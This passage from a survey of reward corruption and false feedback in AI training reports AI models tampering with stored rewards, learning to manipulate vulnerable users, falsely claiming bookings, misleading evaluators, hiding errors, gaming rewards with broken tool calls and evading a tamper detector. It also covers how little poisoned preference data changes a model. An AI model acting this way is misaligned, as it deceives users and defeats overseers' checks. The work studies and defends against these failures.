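- from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that might be corrupt.

The theorem's main assumption is that corruption depends on where the agent is, so that a state that isn't corrupt gives correct reports about everything. This fits a faulty sensor but not a user who wrongly believes that the old project is over, because she will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent is. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover mistakes that can't be undone.

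Some ways of learning meet the conditions more easily than others. Careful evaluations in a secure laboratory and stories about how people behave can both cover any state. An agent in an assistance game learns mainly about the states its human could reach next, so it may get information about a given state from too few other states. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which such an agent misreads the human's actions in one state and stays there permanently.

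An agent that can't cross-check can still reduce the damage by not always choosing the highest observed reward. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all the states that score above a threshold. If q of n states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

or about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt. In a small grid world, one tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, an ordinary learner earned an average true reward of about 0.01, while quantilising agents earned 0.67 to 0.77. With only one good tile they earned 0.05 to 0.38, since they had fewer good places to land.

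### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, adapted decoupling to neural networks. In their method, a supervisor scores how good an action would be, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent simply favours actions with high scores and doesn't plan ahead for future scores. At each step, it does the following:

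1. Draw two actions independently from its current policy, one to take and one to ask about.
2. Take the first action.
3. Receive the supervisor's score for the second action. The action just taken may have corrupted this score.
4. Make the second action more likely in future, in proportion to its score.

Suppose the agent can either tidy the drive, which the supervisor scores at 1, or alter the rating form to add 10 points to every score, which she scores at 0. It currently does each half the time.

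| Action | True score | Average score if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average score if it draws the two separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the drive | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Alter the form | 0 | 10 | 5 |

When the agent asks about the action it takes, altering the form appears 9 points better than tidying. When it draws the action it asks about separately from the one it takes, the extra 10 points are equally likely to go to either action, so tidying keeps its true lead of 1 point. Uesato and colleagues proved that the average update is then the same as it would be without corruption. The agent would get the same protection if the supervisor scored each action before the agent took it, but it would have to wait for her every time.

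The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
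| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. Most of the reduction, though, came from having the agent use approval without planning ahead, so that it didn't look for chances to tamper. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that wasn't trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and got past it in 46% of episodes.

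These results come from two training runs per method, and a program that had learned from the true rewards approved the actions. A human supervisor would have to judge actions she never sees carried out. The proof also assumes that corruption raises or lowers all scores equally. That assumption fails if the agent convinces the user that old folders are always clutter, which raises her score for "delete" but not for "keep". Chatbots constantly face a version of this problem, because a user has to read a reply before she can rate it, and the reply may mislead her.

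### Chatbots trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
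| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for the idea | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the failure | To say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
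| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, and the researchers then trained it on its best- and worst-rated conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The researchers measured it partly by having GPT-4o-mini judge the replies and partly by counting what the simulated users did. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

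In the therapy-style chats, the researchers then made only some of the users easy to exploit. A short description of each user implied either that they depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced, or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the highest total rating because each group gets what it rates well. The same thing happened when the descriptions differed in other ways, so the chatbot didn't need to be told that anyone was gullible.

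Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Training often left scores on tests of flattery and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's. A developer who tests on average users is unlikely to find behaviour that appears only with a few users.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats but improved the test scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This usually helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming to have made bookings but taught it to steer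 users away from booking, which is harder to spot. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from the borderline ones that remained.

When the researchers let the therapy chatbot reason privately before replying, its reasoning nearly always presented the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. This suggests that a monitor reading the reasoning could be reassured. The reasoning doesn't show that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

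The users were language models following a script, and the researchers call their smoking-style conversations unrealistic. They argue that this matters less given the 2% result, because a few real users who rate this way would be enough to cause the problem. The argument is fair for the therapy-style chats, where they ran the 2% experiment, but they didn't repeat it in the other three settings.

### More convincing but no more correct

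Real people can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers before and after RLHF. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the right one of two answers about a long passage. They could use an argument the model had written to help them decide. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

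For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, a program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests, a rule that imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
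|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Assuming right and wrong answers differ by one point of reward, the evaluators' β fell from about 0.3 to about −0.3. An agent that kept using a reliability estimate from before training would have drawn the wrong conclusion from their judgments. A source's reliability can therefore depend on what the agent has learned to show it.

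The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier. Yet between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the training, depending on the task and reward. The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's attempt had failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but passed 58% of the full set.

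Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time. More time or better tools might have helped the evaluators, but today's models would also give them answers that are harder to check.

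### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who supervise agents often can't see the evidence at all, whereas the reading evaluators had all of it but lacked the time to check it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training in which the agent sees everything but the evaluator sees only a log. She judges the agent by the average reward of the behaviours she thinks could have produced that log.

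In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, and not trying is worth 0. A failure loses 5 points if the error is visible and 6 if it is hidden, because a hidden error is harder to fix. Installing normally is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0. But a hidden failure leaves an empty log, so the evaluator has to guess whether the agent failed or never tried. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it failed, she scores an empty log at −0.6 points on average. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 points, so training favours it. Leaving errors visible would look better to her only if she put that chance above 83%.

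An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally prints nothing, and the evaluator takes that to mean the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that he has been working, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

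They call hiding errors *deceptive inflation* and excessive reporting *overjustification*, and proved that whenever training on partial views leads the agent away from the best behaviour, at least one of them must occur. The reason is close to bookkeeping:

apparent reward = true reward + overestimate − underestimate

If the agent's behaviour looks better to the evaluator than the best behaviour but is really worse, then on average she must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than she does the best behaviour. This theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what she sees. It doesn't show how large the loss will be.

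Modelling what the evaluator believes when she sees each log can help. In four test cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But this method can't uncover some preferences. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned error messages off, so no number of comparisons will show how much the evaluator minds the agent turning them off. The researchers also knew exactly what the evaluator believed in these tests, and no developer has that information.

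### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said such ratings can favour agreeable replies, but it blamed a combination of changes, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI didn't report a test that removed the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

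Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but most of their concern was about tone and style. No test used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In terms of the cross-checking theorem, it was another observation from a possibly corrupt state. The expert testers provided a more independent check, but OpenAI overruled them.

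By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to test for flattery before each release, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the figures look good. It also said it would publish known limitations with each update and might let volunteers try some updates early.

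A shorter explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed more of the problem to short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with replies that people like at first and regret later, but it wouldn't help someone like Bob, who has come to believe conspiracy theories and is content.

### Training on user feedback since then

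Developers have kept training on user feedback, and some have described what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the "Love" reactions that people leave on about one in a thousand of its chatbot's messages. The company trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). In live tests, giving the new reward a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

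Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on heart reactions increased, and safety scores fell by a similar amount at both settings. The chatbot also became more bubbly, and when the weight was too high, it learned to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also penalised justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns them down.

A more accurate reward model wouldn't have solved this. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the existing model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. But a Love reaction is weak evidence that a reply was good for the user. Han and colleagues found that people who left more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. That makes the reactions useful to a company that wants to keep its users, but people also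 return to things that do them no good.

The coding company Cursor updates its model, Composer, more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the retrained model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

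Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been throwing out any example with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced how much code it edited if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

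An agent trained to ask clarifying questions can use them to avoid blame as well as to find out what the user wants, and counting its questions doesn't show which it is doing. CIGAsk's reward for useful replies gives an agent less reason to ask empty questions, but it requires knowing the right answer, which Cursor doesn't have for live requests.

Jackson and colleagues argue that agents find it harder to get away with cheating when real users give the feedback, because users are trying to get something done and complain when it fails, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. That works for faults people notice quickly, and Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. It wouldn't have caught the chatbot that falsely told people their trip was booked, because they would have rated it before finding out at the airport.

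## How much harm can deliberately false feedback do, and what limits it?

In the worst case, one person who lies about her preferences can make a trained system almost useless to everyone else, and researchers have changed models' behaviour by falsifying less than 1% of the feedback. People lie to these systems mainly to damage them or to get better results for themselves by exaggerating. Designers can try to discourage exaggeration by making honesty work better for the user, but that won't stop saboteurs, so they also have to limit what false answers can do. Chatbots learned to flatter users from honest ratings, so neither motive explains that behaviour.

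### Exaggerating to get a better result

Suppose Ana cares only about free space on the shared drive and Ben only about keeping old files. The agent learns how much each person values each thing, adds their scores for each plan and picks the plan with the higher total. Plan A frees half the available space and keeps half the old files. Plan B frees three-quarters of the space and keeps none of the files.

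| What Ana reports | Total for plan A | Total for plan B | Agent picks | Ana really gets | Ben really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants space and doesn't mind old files (true) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She wants space and dislikes old files just as strongly (false) | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | B | 0.75 | 0 |

Ana gains 0.25 points by inventing a dislike, and Ben loses 0.5. The numbers come from Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a method *strategyproof* if no labeller can get a result she truly prefers by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other labellers report. They proved that two published methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest labeller can reduce the group's total benefit almost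 to zero.

Making a method strategyproof can be just as harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total. With forty labellers, as in OpenAI's 2022 work on GPT-3, that is 2.5%.

The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting. If there are at least three possible outcomes, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two outcomes. A rule that uses chance can only pick at random among rules of these two kinds. Suppose the rule follows Ana, and her favourite plan is worth 1 point to her and almost nothing to anyone else. Another plan is worth nearly 1 point to each of the k people, including her. The rule picks her favourite, for a total of about 1 point instead of nearly k.

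### Taking the median

The proof allows any combination of plans and preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues get around it by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of the outcome independently of the others. Their method then works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weight on each feature from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
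3. Choose the plan that does best in the worst case, across all the medians that the margins of error allow.

The median limits what exaggeration can achieve. If three people's weights on keeping old files are −0.2, 0.3 and 1, the average is about 0.4 and the median is 0.3. If the first person claims −100, the average falls to about −33, but the median stays at 0.3.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the system has to estimate the weights. Ignoring logarithms, the guarantees are

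gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √(d/n)

shortfall from the best plan ≤ constant × √(d/k) + constant × k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when a labeller's questions cover the possible plans poorly. The second limit also depends on how well the questions cover the best plan. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each person halves the most she can gain by lying. But doubling the number of labellers takes four times as many comparisons from each of them just to keep the last term from growing.

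The main assumption fails for the shared drive, because deleting a folder both frees space and loses files. The proof also treats the median as close to the average when there are many labellers, which is wrong if a minority cares much more than the rest. If four people mildly want a folder gone (−1 each) and one badly needs it (+10), the folder would be kept based on the average (+1.2) but deleted based on the median (−1).

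### Counting votes instead of strengths

The system can also ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that two such rules are exactly strategyproof if people's preferences are weighted sums of known features. One rule holds a vote on each choice the system faces. The other picks a person at random for each choice and does what that person would want. Ana gains nothing by exaggerating, because each rule depends only on which option she prefers.

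Neither rule accounts for how strongly people hold their preferences. In the worst case, where a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, the random rule achieves almost none of the possible benefit. Its losses were limited on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and self-driving car dilemmas, because those preferences didn't follow that pattern.

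Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's answers, behaves much like the random rule, provided the training questions resemble those the system later faces. Nobody gains by lying if people always choose the option they prefer. But someone whose honest answers would be "keep" 60% of the time can increase her influence by always saying "keep".

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, is less reassuring about RLHF. According to the survey, pooling answers from people with different preferences works like a Borda count, in which an option earns points for each rival it beats. Such a count can reward misreporting. The two results differ partly because Wojtowicz and colleagues judge the system on choices between two options. When the system picks one winner from many, a voter can help her favourite by falsely ranking its strongest rival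 last.

### How few false labels are enough?

To test how much false feedback an attacker needs, *PoisonBench* (2024) varied the share of false preference data from 0.01% to 5% and measured how often the trained model mentioned a name chosen in advance. The logarithm of that frequency rose roughly linearly with the share of false data. For one of the names, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters mentioned it about four times as often with each extra percentage point of false data.

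*SAFER* (2025) cites studies in which even smaller amounts were enough. In one, false data making up 0.5% of the preferences gave a model a hidden harmful behaviour. In another, reversing 0.3% of the labels manipulated a model despite conventional defences. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that one ordinary user could change what a small model presents as fact by rating hundreds of interactions, although in their main tests those interactions made up a tenth of the training data.

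One theorem supports the idea that honest feedback dilutes false feedback. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied models that score replies using fixed features. Reversing one label changes the training signal by at most a fixed amount, so the number of reversals needed for an attack grows at least in proportion to how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. The paper also gives tests that can certify that no attack with a given number of reversals will succeed.

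But honest data counteract a false claim only if they are relevant to it. If nobody else rates answers about the old project, a million ratings of other answers may offer little protection. In some experiments, adding clean data even made unwanted behaviour more common. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples instead of preferences. The unwanted behaviour appeared 70% of the time when about 5% of 100,000 examples were poisoned, but only 26% of the time when half of 300,000 were. A low percentage of false data therefore does not by itself show that a model is safe.

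### Losses that correct for false labels

A developer who knows that a share ε of labels is false can change the training loss. The standard correction replaces the loss on each comparison with

((1 − ε) × loss on the label as given − ε × loss on the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

If each label is reversed with the same probability ε, independently of everything else, then on average the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. The method requires ε to be known and below one half.

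In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai tested this correction and several other defences on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts, with 30% of the labels reversed. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained normally on the true labels, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so lower values are better.

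| Training method | No false labels | Reversed at random | Reversed where each label matters most | Reversed to reach a chosen result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Remove the most influential comparisons | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving far from the starting model | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
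| Removal plus penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, designed for changes in who gives feedback | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The corrected loss removed three-quarters of the damage from random errors but nearly quadrupled the damage from a targeted attack. *PoisonBench* also found this loss more vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

In the shared drive example, suppose 80 of 100 honest answers about client folders would be "keep", and hostile sources reverse 40 of those 80. The agent now sees 60 answers of "delete". If it assumes that 30% of labels are reversed at random, it infers that the true share of "delete" is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.4, or 75%, which is further from the honest 20% than the 60% it saw.

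*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance that a label is reversed vary from one comparison to the next. If its description of the reversals is right, the model that does best on the false labels also does best on the true ones. But its guarantee about learning the pattern of reversals holds only when training starts from an accurate reward model, which a developer under attack may not have.

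### Removing the most influential comparisons

Yang and colleagues designed the removal method in the table. It doesn't try to detect lies. It calculates how much reversing each label would change training, then discards the K comparisons with the largest effect. Whichever K or fewer labels are false, the training signal differs from the honest one by at most

distortion from the discarded data + K × δ / (N − K)

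where N is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest effect among those that remain. The guarantee applies to models with fixed features, and K must be at least the true number of false labels.

Discarding comparisons worked well when the false labels were the most influential ones. In the targeted attack, the discarded comparisons included only 42% of the false labels, and the method did worse than ordinary training because it also removed useful honest data.

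Protecting against false labels distorts the model even when everyone is honest. If the developer prepares for 30% false labels and there are none, removing influential comparisons moves the model by 0.018, reducing their weight moves it by 0.007, and the penalty moves it by 0.069. In tests on three datasets, combining the penalty with either removal or reduced weight beat ordinary training when 20% to 30% of labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could distort the model more than the attack did.

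### Checking the people who answer

A developer can also estimate which users are reliable. *Users as Annotators* (2025) has users compare answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This method needs no trusted labels for individual questions, but it assumes that someone who judges well on these comparisons also judges honestly on others.

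Filtering out annotators can also change the result substantially. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. They take this as evidence that much of the original feedback was noise. It also means that whoever sets the filter strongly influences what the model learns. Filtering for consistency can still miss deliberately false feedback, because a careful liar can be perfectly consistent.

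### A limit that holds for any strategy

The strongest guarantee here comes from Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They consider an adversary who sees everything the system has learned so far and adapts each false answer to it. Each piece of feedback has a fixed chance of coming from the adversary, who can choose any value within set bounds. They proved that, whatever he does,

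long-run average harm ≤ the maximum of (harm now + expected change in λ)

where λ can be any function of the model's current state, and the maximum covers every state and every false answer he could give. In the long run the average change in λ is zero, so including it doesn't alter the average harm, and an average can't exceed the maximum. A program then searches for a λ that makes the limit as low as possible.

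The bounds limit how far false feedback can move a running average of star ratings. If honest ratings average 4 stars and 2% of ratings come from an adversary, he does the most damage by always giving 1 star. This lowers the expected average by 0.02 × 3, or 0.06 stars. If he could enter any number, he could lower the average by any amount.

Bose and colleagues tested their calculated limits on harm using image classifiers, with an adversary controlling 1% to 5% of the data. Every attack they tried did less harm than the calculated limit. They also applied the method to a simple reward model for helpfulness and correctness. A designer can lower the limit by penalising large weights or adding noise during training, but has to weigh this against accuracy on honest data. The calculations cover linear models and have not yet been extended to deep networks trained on human feedback.

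### When hostile sources coordinate

The corrected loss fails when liars coordinate, because their errors no longer cancel. Coordination can also defeat reliability estimates that depend on an honest majority, because a few liars may outnumber the honest sources on a topic that few others rate.

Strategyproofness offers less protection than its name suggests, because it only rules out gains from one person lying alone. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay vote on whether an agent should keep or delete each of two folders, and the majority decides. Dana strongly wants to keep the first and mildly wants to delete the second. Eli strongly wants to keep the second and mildly wants to delete the first. Fay wants to delete both. If they vote honestly, the agent deletes both folders. If Dana and Eli both vote to keep both, the agent keeps them, and Dana and Eli are each better off, though neither could have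 gained by lying alone.

The removal method and the certified limits do allow for coordination, since their proofs treat all false answers as coming from a single attacker. Their guarantees hold as long as the attackers' combined share of the answers stays within what the designer assumed. Limiting each account's influence doesn't keep the share that low, because one person can open many accounts. If the agent gives every account one vote on the old folder, a colleague with ten accounts gets ten votes.
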